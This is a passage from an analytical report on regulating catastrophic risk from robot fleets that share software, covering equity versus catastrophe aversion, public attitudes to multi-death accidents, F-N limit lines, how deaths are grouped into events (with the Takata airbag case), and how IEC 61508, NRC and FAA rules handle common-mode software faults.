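Many people think that a fair society should not concentrate danger on a few people. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this preference conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of dying and another has none. If a regulator instead gives each of them an independent 10% chance, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the outcomes are more spread out. The chance that both die rises from zero to 1%, and the chance that nobody dies rises from 80% to 81%. If two independent risks p and q have a fixed sum, the chance of a double death is p × q, which is largest when p and q are equal. Someone who always prefers the equal split must therefore accept a greater chance of many deaths.

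Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin gave 53 people such a choice. In their story, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease, and there isn't enough serum to protect everyone fully. A health officer can give everyone a small dose, which lowers each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 people in the north, which lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. Ten people are expected to die either way. The number of deaths varies slightly more with equal doses, with a variance of 9 instead of 8.75, but all but one participant chose them. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. The participants probably cared about the southerners and gave little thought to the variance.

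Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, an assumption that shared software undermines. A coin-toss example from the economist Peter Diamond shows what changes when risks are not independent. In each row below, the expected number of deaths is one.

| Arrangement | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann and Ben both live | Ann and Ben both die |
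| Alternating fate | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ben lives, Ann dies |
| Fixed victim | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann lives, Ben dies |

Ann and Ben each face a 50% risk of death under both shared fate and alternating fate, so a regulator can switch from shared to alternating fate and prevent both from dying without treating either person less fairly beforehand. Some people would still prefer shared fate because it never leaves one person alive and the other dead. A robot fleet with a common shock partly resembles shared fate. If its developer could make the failures less correlated while keeping everyone's individual risk the same, Keeney's conflict would not arise.

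In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend Keeney's result to dependent risks and work out when increasing both equity and correlation makes a situation more catastrophic. For fleets, the conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophes can return when a safety measure exposes some people before others. Suppose a company tries every new version in the same town before releasing it elsewhere. This may prevent a 40-death accident, but the people in that town bear most of the risk from new faults. The company could reduce the unfairness by using a different town each time.

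### Public reactions and the number of deaths

Regulators have sometimes defended multi-fatality aversion by appealing to public opinion. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept the toll from many small accidents more readily than a smaller toll from rare, severe ones. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) used several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths, N, adequately describes how society reacts, whatever the exponent. One reason they give is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble.

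Waymo's flood recall fits their argument. Nobody died, so N^a would score the event at zero, but it was an important warning about every other car with the same software. By contrast, a familiar kind of accident may kill many people and reveal almost nothing new.

Surveys also provide less support for multi-fatality aversion than regulators have assumed. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen favour the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls, three favour avoiding it, and three are mixed.

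When Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent the large accidents. In an earlier study by Slovic and colleagues of several hundred students, more than 70% said they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person than the number that kill 300.

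Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents varied the number of accidents and the deaths in each, and people's choices gave an estimated exponent of 0.84. With that exponent, one accident with 40 deaths would count as much as about 22 accidents with one death each, and Fleet B's score would be 0.38, slightly better than Fleet A's.

The main contrary result comes from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each of the 100. One death is expected in both cases, but the independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. One hundred of the 118 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

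Hubert and colleagues and Itaoka and colleagues conducted the other two studies that found aversion. Hubert and colleagues questioned 22 senior public administrators in France, who were strongly averse to accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths, perhaps partly because they were responsible for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent road accidents with single deaths, but about 40% of public administrators gave priority to large accidents, about 40% to small ones, and the rest had no preference.

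The wording of the question can reverse which option most people prefer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would certainly result in 400 deaths, and the other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome. A company that asks people about the lives its robots save might therefore get a different answer than a newspaper that asks about the deaths they cause.

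These surveys show that regulators cannot assume the public wants extra weight on large accidents. They are weaker evidence that the public wants less weight on them, because the choices were hypothetical, few participants had made decisions for a whole society, and most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may also find it hard to feel that 300 deaths are much worse than 100, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If numbing explains an exponent below 1, regulators have little reason to use that exponent.

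Participants in Rheinberger's experiment also explained that they would hold the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. Few people would regard 40 deaths from one faulty robot update as random, because investigators could trace them to a file that a company had sent. None of the 19 results concerns robots, so it is unclear whether people would judge such an accident like a road crash or a nuclear accident.

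Research for HSE also suggests that blame may matter more than numbers. In one study reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), people gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing car users' deaths, but the questions had described the car drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths. When the researchers used their statistical model to remove this difference, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car user's death. In another study, 78 people in focus groups clearly dreaded train accidents and fires in public places. Their low chance of dying in these ways tended to offset the dread, so the researchers recommended one value for every prevented death, £1.38 million at 2004 prices. They had asked mainly about people's own safety, though, and a review in the same report suggests that the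 scale of an accident may matter more when people think as citizens.

### The inconsistency of limit lines

A regulator who decides to give large accidents extra weight must also choose a method for doing so. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines are a poor method because they can give unreasonable and inconsistent results.

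The unreasonable results occur because a line tests only the worst point on the curve, so a site can fail with far fewer expected deaths than one that passes. Giving extra weight to large accidents does not justify these results, as two hypothetical plants tested against the line F = 0.01/N show.

| | Single-scenario plant | Many-scenario plant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible accidents | One, with 50 deaths, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year | Every size up to 1,000 deaths, with a curve exactly on the line |
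| Frequency of 50 or more deaths | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Verdict | Fails by 5% | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0105 | about 0.075 |
| Score with a = 1.5 | 0.074 | about 0.92 |
| Score with a = 2 | 0.525 | about 19.9 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the plant that passes is about 12 times worse than the one that fails, and with an exponent of 2, about 38 times worse. It has accidents with 50 or more deaths almost as often as the other plant, and many of these are much larger. It also has a great many small accidents.

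The inconsistency appears when an analyst combines two systems. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, gives an example with the line F = 1/N. One system has an accident with ten deaths every ten years, and another has an accident with 100 deaths every 100 years. Each is at its limit, so the two together should be at a combined limit of 2/N. But the combined frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 per year, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2, and the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is 50% of its limit. If both systems had accidents 1.5 times as often, each would fail on its own, but together they would pass, reaching at most 83% of the combined limit.

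Expected deaths do not have this problem. Each of Høj's systems has one expected death a year, and together they have two. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. To calculate it, a regulator assigns a harm score to an accident with N deaths, multiplies the score by the accident's frequency, and adds the results for all accidents. N^a is one example of such a score. The exponent a can be 1 or larger, so someone can accept Evans and Verlander's objection to lines and still think that large accidents deserve extra weight.

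One reply is that a line is only a guide to which risks need closer attention. Rheinberger and Treich describe a process in which regulators discard the options that fail a societal limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Used this way, the line would not excuse the many-scenario plant from further improvement. The reply is weaker for options discarded at the start, because a cost-benefit comparison might have shown that one of them was the best. Rheinberger and Treich also object that such limits have no good theoretical foundation.

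Another reply is that lines protect against errors in the estimates, such as a wrong guess about how often Fleet B's shock occurs. If it occurred once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 0.4 to 0.76 a year. A limit that is especially strict for large accidents leaves some margin for this kind of error.

This is a good argument for caution about uncertain frequencies, but a rare accident with one death may be just as hard to predict as a rare accident with 40. A regulator can also include the uncertainty when calculating expected deaths. If there is a 90% chance that the shock comes once in 1,000 years and a 10% chance that it comes once in 100, its average frequency is 0.0019 a year, and Fleet B's expected deaths are about 0.44. In 2013, Tim Bedford proposed a measure of harm that has one parameter for aversion to large accidents and a separate one for uncertainty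 about their frequency. Still, no calculation helps if the analyst never thought of the accident or if a company has reasons to underestimate it. A separate limit on large accidents at least forces the company to write down an estimate that others can challenge.

### Forty deaths in forty towns

The reasons for multi-fatality aversion mostly come from accidents that happen in one place. Suppose Fleet B's shock is a faulty update that kills one person in each of 40 towns on the same afternoon. No town loses its school or main employer. Injuries spread out this way would also be easier to treat. If 40 people were injured, one in each town, no hospital would run out of surgeons, and about four people would die instead of 17, using the invented survival rates above. Hospitals could still have trouble if they relied on the same robots to move patients or deliver medicine, because the fault might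 disable them in every hospital on the day it injured people.

Wherever the deaths occurred, the developer would face claims from all 40 families at once, along with claims from everyone whose robots had stopped working. Rheinberger and Treich note that a firm may not have enough money to pay for a large accident, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. They add that governments can respond by requiring insurance. That would cover the unpaid claims without counting each death more heavily.

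Deaths spread across many places can also be evidence of a shared defect, and that evidence may be stronger than if the deaths had occurred together. Forty deaths in one building could have a local cause, such as a blocked exit, but deaths in many towns on the same afternoon suggest a cause the robots share. In Fleet A, where failures are independent, two deaths would fall on the same day only about once in 4,600 years. Investigators who saw even two deaths on the same day would therefore have good reason to check the software before letting the other robots continue.

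But this evidence does not grow with N as N^a suggests, because investigators learn a great deal from the second death and very little from the fortieth. A burst may even be easier to learn from than 40 deaths spread over two years. The public may lose trust in the robots after a burst, and withdrawing them could lead to more deaths if they are safer than the people or machines that replace them. A regulator could estimate those deaths too, but the number would depend more on how many robots shared the defect and how long they were out of service than on whether ten or 40 people died on the first afternoon. Two robots that make the same dangerous movement on the same day deserve an investigation for a shared defect even if neither hits anyone.

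## What counts as one event and whose deaths are added up

An F-N curve requires a death toll for each accident. The deaths from a refinery explosion clearly belong to one event because they happen within minutes and close together. A toxic cloud spreads further, but it has one source and disperses within hours. A fault in shared robot software can kill people in many towns at once, or one at a time over months. Before comparing these deaths with a limit, regulators have to decide which of them belong to one event and whose robots to include on one curve. HSE's limit concerns the deaths of 50 or more people "in a single event", but it does not define where one event ends and the next begins.

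### Three rules for grouping deaths

A place rule counts each accident at one place as one event. A trigger rule groups all the accidents that one trigger causes within a stated time into one event, wherever they happen. A defect rule groups all the accidents that one defect causes until it is fixed in every copy.

If a cracked valve at a chemical plant releases gas that kills 20 people, all three rules usually count one event with 20 deaths. Their counts differ greatly when copies of one product kill people in different places. The table uses a 24-hour window for the trigger rule.

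| Deaths | Place rule | Trigger rule | Defect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robots each kill one person in 40 buildings within an hour | 40 events with one death | One event with 40 deaths | One event with 40 deaths |
| The same 40 deaths over six months | 40 events with one death | About 40 events with one death | One event with 40 deaths |
| Takata airbag inflators in the United States | 28 events with one death | 28 events with one death | One event with 28 deaths, or several smaller ones |

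The rule for grouping deaths into events determines whether they appear at the left-hand end of the curve, as many small events, or in its tail, as a few large ones. The expected number of deaths is the same either way.

The place rule is misleading for the 40 deaths within an hour because it gives Fleet B the same curve as Fleet A. It may suit hospital planning, but the owners all have to decide at once whether to switch off their robots, so the deaths are one event for them.

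The same deaths are harder to group into events when they are spread over six months. Suppose a faulty update makes a robot dangerous only in an uncommon scene, and 40 robots meet such a scene at random times during the half-year. Probably nobody dies in the first 24 hours after the update, so the trigger rule counts the later deaths separately. A regulator could instead treat an event as continuing until a set time passes without another death. The 40 deaths would typically form about nine events if that time is a week, and almost certainly one if it is a month.

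Insurers also have difficulty deciding what counts as one event. Contracts that cover their storm losses often treat all those within 72 hours as one event. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, the leaseholder and his insurers went to court over whether the two aircraft had caused one insured "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policy wording differed.

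A regulator could base the window on how quickly a developer can stop its robots. Nobody can do much to prevent the later deaths in a burst that lasts an hour, but by the fourth month of a series the developer has had time to notice a pattern. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service less than an hour after requests surged in the 2025 blackout, so a one-day window may be longer than necessary. With a window set this way, an F-N limit would apply to bursts, while a series would count towards the average rate.

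A drawback of this approach is that it treats a developer that corrects a fault after five deaths the same as one that waits until all 40 people have died, because both would have only single-death events. Under the defect rule, the first would have an event with five deaths and the second an event with 40, which rewards the quicker correction.

### The Takata inflators

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate to produce gas. Heat and humidity can degrade this chemical until it explodes with too much force, blowing apart its metal canister and hitting people in the car with fragments (AP, *US reports 28th death caused by exploding Takata air bag inflators*, 2024). NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States since 2009 (Insurance Journal, 2024), and El Cronista's *Takata recall warning* gives the same count.

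Each death required a separate crash, so the place rule and the trigger rule both count the deaths one at a time. The death rate would not have raised much alarm either. According to NHTSA, about 67 million inflators are under recall in the United States. If each spent ten years in a car, one person died for every 24 million years of inflator use. Robots in Fleet A and Fleet B kill one person every 25,000 robot-years, about 1,000 times as often.

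The defect rule reflects what the deaths had in common, but someone who applied it in 2010 would have treated the event as over far too early. *Mission relative aux véhicules équipés d'airbags de la marque Takata* (Auverlot and Ledenvic, 2025), a report for the French government, gives the history. The first two fatal accidents it lists occurred in Oklahoma and Virginia in 2009. Investigators blamed manufacturing faults, Honda recalled about 500,000 vehicles, and NHTSA closed its inquiry in 2010. In August 2013, an inflator from outside the recalled batches burst in Florida, an early sign that the propellant itself deteriorated with age. By then, garages had often replaced recalled inflators with new Takata ones, which would also deteriorate.

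It is not even clear that this was one defect. Auverlot and Ledenvic describe at least four:

- a faulty press and damp conditions in production, which spoiled some batches
- ageing of the ammonium nitrate in hot, humid places
- a different propellant in inflators from 1995 to 2000, some of which burst two decades later
- bad welds on some newer inflators that contained a drying agent

Some trucks had a manufacturing fault as well as an ageing propellant. Grouping deaths by supplier would combine them all into one event, while grouping them by physical cause would give several smaller events. A defective robot policy could raise the same question if it misjudged both children and wheelchairs, because the errors might come from one gap in its training data or from two.

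It is also unclear when the event ends. About 50 million of the 67 million inflators had been repaired or otherwise accounted for by January 2021, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Auverlot and Ledenvic expect more deaths and conclude that carmakers find it hard to repair more than 80 to 90% of recalled vehicles. Developers can correct software much faster, but the event continues if the fix does not work.

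The recorded death toll can also rise long after the deaths occur. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) gave 16 US deaths, and the 2021 report gave 18. NHTSA confirmed the 28th death in 2024, but it had occurred in 2018. A curve drawn in early 2020 would have shown this event at N = 16, even though at least one more person had already died.

Worldwide totals are less certain. In 2024, AP reported at least 36 deaths worldwide. BBC's *Deadly airbag fault sees 2.5m cars recalled in France* attributes 18 French deaths to the inflators, so France and the United States alone now account for 46. Sixteen of the French deaths occurred in overseas territories, where the climate is hotter, so the total for only mainland France and Corsica would be two.

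These difficulties make the defect rule awkward for an F-N limit, which requires an estimate of N before anyone has died. The rule is more useful for investigations, because it would count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, five months apart, as one event, as an engineer looking for their cause would want to.

### HSE's footnote

After defining an event, a regulator must still choose an accounting unit, which is the site, operator, product or software version whose accidents are plotted on one curve. HSE's limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", which a footnote defines as an activity "from which risk is assessed as a whole". The examples include pipelines and railway lines, so a unit can be hundreds of kilometres long. The railway example suggests that a unit can also involve several companies, since more than one may run trains on the line.

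A software version fits the definition fairly well. Its developer tests one set of parameters and relies on the results for every copy, so in that sense the developer already assesses the risk as a whole.

The examples fit a shared software fault less well. A pipeline may leak anywhere along its route, but each leak endangers only the people near it. To assess the whole pipeline, an analyst adds up the frequencies of separate accidents. For a shared software fault, the analyst must also add up deaths from different places within one accident. The definition also gives little guidance on a new technology, because it does not say which risks to assess together. Dutch analysts divided pipelines into kilometre lengths, while HSE's footnote treats a pipeline as one activity.

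HSE gives a reason to add up widely spread risks. An activity can pose a low average risk to each person while the total risk across the population is still unacceptable, judging by the political response to an event such as a railway disaster. But HSE also warns that adding up different risks may require weights that nobody agrees on, such as how much a child's death should count relative to an elderly person's.

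### Two hundred sites that all pass

Suppose Fleet B's 10,000 robots work at 200 sites with 50 robots each, and its shock kills one person at each of 40 sites. Single-death accidents happen at each site 0.36 ÷ 200 = 0.0018 times a year. The shock kills someone at a given site 0.001 × 40 ÷ 200 = 0.0002 times a year. Each site therefore has 0.002 expected deaths a year and never more than one death in an event.

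The extended British line, F = 0.01/N, permits a fatal accident at a site 0.01 times a year. Every site is at one-fifth of this limit, so all 200 pass. The fleet as a whole fails, at 36 times the limit for N = 1 and four times the limit for N = 40. (The sites would fail Hong Kong's stricter line by a factor of two.)

Fleet A, divided in the same way, also has 0.002 expected deaths per site and never more than one death in an event. Its sites have the same curves as Fleet B's, so a regulator who looked at one site at a time could not tell the fleets apart.

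The result does not depend on the deaths falling so evenly. If the shock's 40 deaths occurred at random among the sites, a few sites would usually have two. But any particular site would have two or more deaths in one event only about once in 58,000 years, and the line allows this once in 200 years.

The shock is visible again with larger units. The table assumes that events follow the trigger rule and that the shock's deaths are spread evenly.

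| Accounting unit | Robots | Fatal accidents, as a multiple of the limit at N = 1 | Deaths in a shock | Shock frequency, as a multiple of the limit at that N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 50 | 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 0.02 |
| Owner with 5 sites | 250 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One of eight countries | 1,250 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Owner with 100 sites | 5,000 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Software version | 10,000 | 36 | 40 | 4 |

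An owner with five sites is exactly at the limit, and a slightly larger owner using the same robots would exceed it. A developer that runs all its robots itself would exceed the limit, but if it sold them to 200 warehouses, each warehouse would be within it. If eight countries each counted only their own deaths, the shock would be within the limit in every country.

A regulator sees the full size of the shock only if both the event and the unit are defined broadly. If the unit is the whole fleet but each event is confined to one place, the shock is counted as 40 separate accidents. If an event can span many places but the unit is one site, the curve includes only that site's share of the deaths.

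Site-by-site accounting can also hide individual risk. A technician who maintains robots at 20 sites faces danger at all of them, and no single site's records would show her total risk. Stanley and colleagues stress that individual risk has to include every hazard a person faces.

### Failing for size alone

Adding everything up can produce the opposite error, where an activity fails the limit even though it is clearly worth keeping. HSE writes that electricity gives each person a yearly risk of death of roughly one in a million, but saves many more lives. Britain had about 59 million people at the time, so that risk meant about 59 deaths a year. If the national electricity supply counted as one major industrial activity, it would exceed the extended British limit at N = 1 by a factor of about 6,000.

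An ordinary employer with 10,000 workers would also exceed the limit. At the American rate of 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, its expected deaths would be 0.4 a year, the same as Fleet A's and 40 times the limit. At Fleet A's rate of deaths per robot, a fleet of 250 would just meet the limit and a fleet of a million would have 4,000 times the limit, although each robot is equally safe. If the million robots had replaced older machines that killed twice as many people, withdrawing the robots to meet the limit and going back to the older machines would cause 40 more deaths a year.

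One correction is to let the limit grow with the fleet, much as the British committee on dangerous goods adjusted its scrutiny level to the tonnage at each port. If each of Fleet B's 200 sites adds 0.01/N to the limit, the limit for the whole fleet is 2/N. The single deaths then pass, at 0.361 a year against a limit of 2. But the limit would also allow a 40-death accident once in 20 years, and Fleet B's shock would be at one-fiftieth of the limit.

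An allowance that grows with the fleet makes sense for independent accidents, because a fleet with twice as many robots does twice as much work. It makes much less sense for faulty updates, because doubling the fleet does not require twice as many updates, and each faulty one may kill twice as many people.

### The case for counting by software version

The best reason to make the software version the accounting unit is that it covers the robots that a flaw in the policy can affect. The result then doesn't depend on how many companies own the robots or how many warehouses they work in. The developer can also usually correct the flaw.

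Regulators already count deaths from a shared part across several brands. NHTSA's *What to Know* describes replacement airbag inflators, unrelated to Takata's, marked "DTN60DB". By September 2026, NHTSA had linked them to 11 deaths, according to Reuters' *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese airbag component*. Eight people died in General Motors cars and three in Hyundais, so either carmaker's total alone would have understated the danger of the part.

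Takata also illustrates the risk of relying on one region's safety record. In 2016 the company gave some European carmakers a map of 68 known ruptures, none of them in the European Union, and blamed the American cases on its Mexican factory. Auverlot and Ledenvic report that several carmakers concluded the risk was acceptable for a few more years and kept the option of installing the inflators. But the design was also at fault, and Takata's German factory used the same design. The first fatal accident in France came in 2018, in Guadeloupe. Takata's false assurances contributed to the carmakers' mistake, but so did the clean regional record, which was weak evidence about a part that aged faster elsewhere.

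One objection to counting deaths by version is that versions share parts. A developer might release a new version every month with the same vision model and the same blind spots. If the count restarted with each release, deaths from one flaw would be divided among many versions. A developer could also run slightly different versions at the same time. Suppose Fleet B's robots used ten versions, with 1,000 robots each, and the shock affected all of them. It would kill four people per version, at a frequency of 0.001 a year. The limit for four deaths is 0.0025 a year, so each version would meet it, even though the shock would kill 40 people in total.

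A regulator could treat all robot versions that share the faulty part as one accounting unit. However, each part is shared by a different set of robots. A vision model may be present in several developers' robots, a map may cover only one city, and a mobile network may serve robots that have no software in common. One robot would then belong to several units, and each accident would count toward the unit for the part that caused it. This is more complicated than drawing a single boundary, as around a refinery, but it describes the danger better. The main difficulty is that analysts must know which parts each robot uses, and they may not know the cause of an accident for months.

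Identifying the part can be hard. DTN, the Chinese company that NHTSA names as the maker of the replacement inflators, replied that nobody could prove it had made them. Software is easier to identify, since an investigator can check whether two robots have identical parameters. But if an owner has trained the policy further on local data, that robot will have different parameters and may still have the same flaw.

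Another objection is that a fleet can have several owners. HSE's example of a chemical site refers to plant "within the control of one company", but a robot's safety depends on both its developer and its owner. A hospital decides where its robots work, who may walk near them and whether staff maintain the brakes. If one hospital neglects the brakes, it seems unfair to count the resulting deaths against the developer or the other owners. But no owner could have prevented the deaths in Fleet B's shock by maintaining the robots well. A regulator could therefore count accidents with local causes by site and accidents with shared causes by software version, as long as it did not let companies classify their own accidents unchecked.

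Good results in one setting can also hide danger in another. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk of a particular event from aggregated risk, which covers a longer time, a wider area or several systems. It argues that an open environment such as road traffic requires assessing aggregated risk, because nobody can foresee every event. But it also cites Philip Koopman and William Widen's warning about "risk subsidy", in which a system that is safer overall still behaves unacceptably in certain conditions. For example, a robot policy might prevent many deaths in warehouses but cause a few extra ones in nursing homes. Its average would look excellent, so nursing homes would need their own limits.

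Counting deaths by software version also requires owners to share their accident records. A warehouse with 50 robots would expect one death in 500 years, so its own records would almost never reveal a pattern. Each shared record would have to include the software version and the time of the accident. Without the times, an investigator could not tell 40 deaths in an hour from 40 deaths in six months.

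## How existing safety rules treat faults present in every copy

Engineers usually guard against a part failing by adding a second one. A second copy of a program does not protect against a mistake in the program, because the copy contains the same mistake. Regulators of industrial machinery, reactors, aircraft and cars have dealt with this problem in quite different ways. Most of their rules concern copies inside one machine or one plant, whereas a robot fleet runs copies in thousands of machines.

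### Software faults under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. It distinguishes random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures, which follow from a cause such as a design mistake. All software failures are systematic. Replacing a part with an identical one does not fix a systematic failure, so someone has to change the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure.

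For random hardware failures, the standard sets numerical targets at four safety integrity levels. The table shows the targets for safety functions in continuous use and the failures they would permit in a fleet that works 40 million robot-hours a year, as Fleet A and Fleet B each do.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 40 to 400 |
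| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 40 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 to 4 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 to 0.4 |

A dangerous failure is one that would stop the safety function from working if someone needed it, so many such failures would injure nobody. Designers estimate the rate of these failures from records of similar components and use a beta factor to account for shared causes.

The standard lists software development methods, such as coding rules, independent reviews and systematic testing, and recommends more of them at higher levels, but it does not require developers to calculate a failure rate for software. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" method has to justify the omission.

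This difference exists because software does not wear out. Suppose a program mishandles one sensor reading. If that reading occurs every day at noon in one factory and never in another, every copy in the first factory fails daily at noon and no copy in the second ever fails. The failure rate therefore depends on the factory as much as on the program, and a developer who knew which reading caused the failures would fix the program instead of calculating how often it fails.

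Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that probabilities still apply to software failures, which are random from the user's point of view because nobody knows where the faults are or when the inputs that trigger them will arrive. A program can therefore have a meaningful failure rate, but testing cannot show that the rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

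IEC 61508 lets designers claim higher safety integrity for two elements together than for either alone if they can show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same program would not qualify, because they contain the same faults.

Learned policies fit this system badly. Its methods depend on developers writing down what the software must do, tracing each requirement to a piece of the design and having someone read the result. Nobody can write a requirement for every scene a robot may meet, or learn much by reading a policy's parameters. At levels 2 to 4, the standard advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, which people sometimes mistake for a general ban. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, separates AI that can meet existing standards from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods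 are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

A robot maker can avoid the problem by keeping the learned policy out of the safety functions. A simpler controller then stops the arm when a person comes too close, whatever the policy commands. This is sensible, but IEC 61508 then provides little guidance on the policy itself. The standard's targets also apply to each safety function separately, so they are the same whether there is one robot or a million.

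### Digital controls in nuclear plants

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when instruments detect trouble. It has several redundant channels, but if they all run the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of such systems, names identical copies of software as a possible source of common-mode failure. It adds that all but a few relatively simple digital controls can fail in too many ways to be fully tested. A shared fault may stop the system from acting when the plant needs it, or make it act when nothing is wrong. Likewise, a fault in a shared robot policy could make every arm freeze or every arm move.

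The NRC asks applicants to suppose that such a failure happens and then show how the plant would cope. Under its policy of 1993, a plant needed a different means of protection wherever a shared failure could disable a safety function. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper also known by its number, SECY-22-0076, proposed to let applicants use risk analysis to argue that they could do without an automatic backup of this kind. The Commission approved the proposal with changes in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sets out the resulting policy, which has four points:

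1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough variety among them, to withstand shared digital failures.
2. The applicant analyses each such failure with realistic assumptions, a risk analysis or both.
3. The applicant must show that the failure is preventable, that its effects are manageable or that it adds little risk. If the failure is significant and other measures are not demonstrably adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
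4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

The diverse means does not have to do the same job in the same way, or meet the full standard for safety equipment. An operator may work it by hand if there is time. The Commission changed "may" to "must" in the third point of the staff's draft, so applicants are required to make the demonstration described there. It also relaxed the fourth point by allowing a different approach that gives a comparable level of safety.

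Despite the new emphasis on risk, the staff would not accept an estimate of how rarely the software fails. Dorman explains that experience is too limited to quantify this probability with confidence. For the most important systems, an applicant therefore cannot argue that good design has made the failure improbable enough to ignore. The staff instead expect a bounding calculation, which uses a deliberately pessimistic value.

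Suppose an accident begins once in 10,000 years, and the digital system is meant to keep it from damaging the reactor core. If analysts assume that the software always fails, the frequency of core damage rises by 10⁻⁴ a year. Another NRC guide normally rules out increases above 10⁻⁵. If operators have a separate manual control and use it successfully 99 times in 100, the increase falls to 10⁻⁶, which the NRC might accept. (The accident frequency and the operators' success rate are invented.) Analysts can therefore show that the backup is worth having without knowing how reliable the software is.

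This approach would suit learned policies, whose failure rates are at least as hard to estimate. But the NRC applies it to one facility at a time. If 20 reactors had the same faulty controls, the policy would require each to have its defences, but it would not require an assessment of what happens if all 20 shut down on the same day.

The policy is not a regulation. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would make its central demand legally binding by requiring designers of safety systems to address common-mode failures. Guidance would still cover how they should do so.

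### Aircraft certification and the risk of a known defect

US rules for large aircraft forbid any single failure that would be catastrophic. Combinations of failures that would be catastrophic must be extremely improbable, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident in a million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a hundredth of the total for systems:

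10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Under the guidance on these rules, failures count as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Two computers running the same program would therefore give little protection against a mistake in the program. Developers follow a software standard, DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for the most critical programs. As in IEC 61508, they do not calculate how often a mistake will occur.

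These rules apply to a new design. When the FAA finds a defect in aircraft already in service, it has to decide how urgently to act. Before it adopted a formal method in 2011, the FAA relied mainly on engineering judgement for most such decisions. FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* explains how to add up the risk over every aircraft that could have the defect, whoever owns it. A revised draft appeared for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). For defects that strike at a constant rate, the draft uses the formula

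expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO.

F is how often the defect appears per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft, and T is the days left in the fleet's life. CP is the chance that the defect then leads to a crash, FIR is the share of people on board who would die, and EO is the number of people on board.

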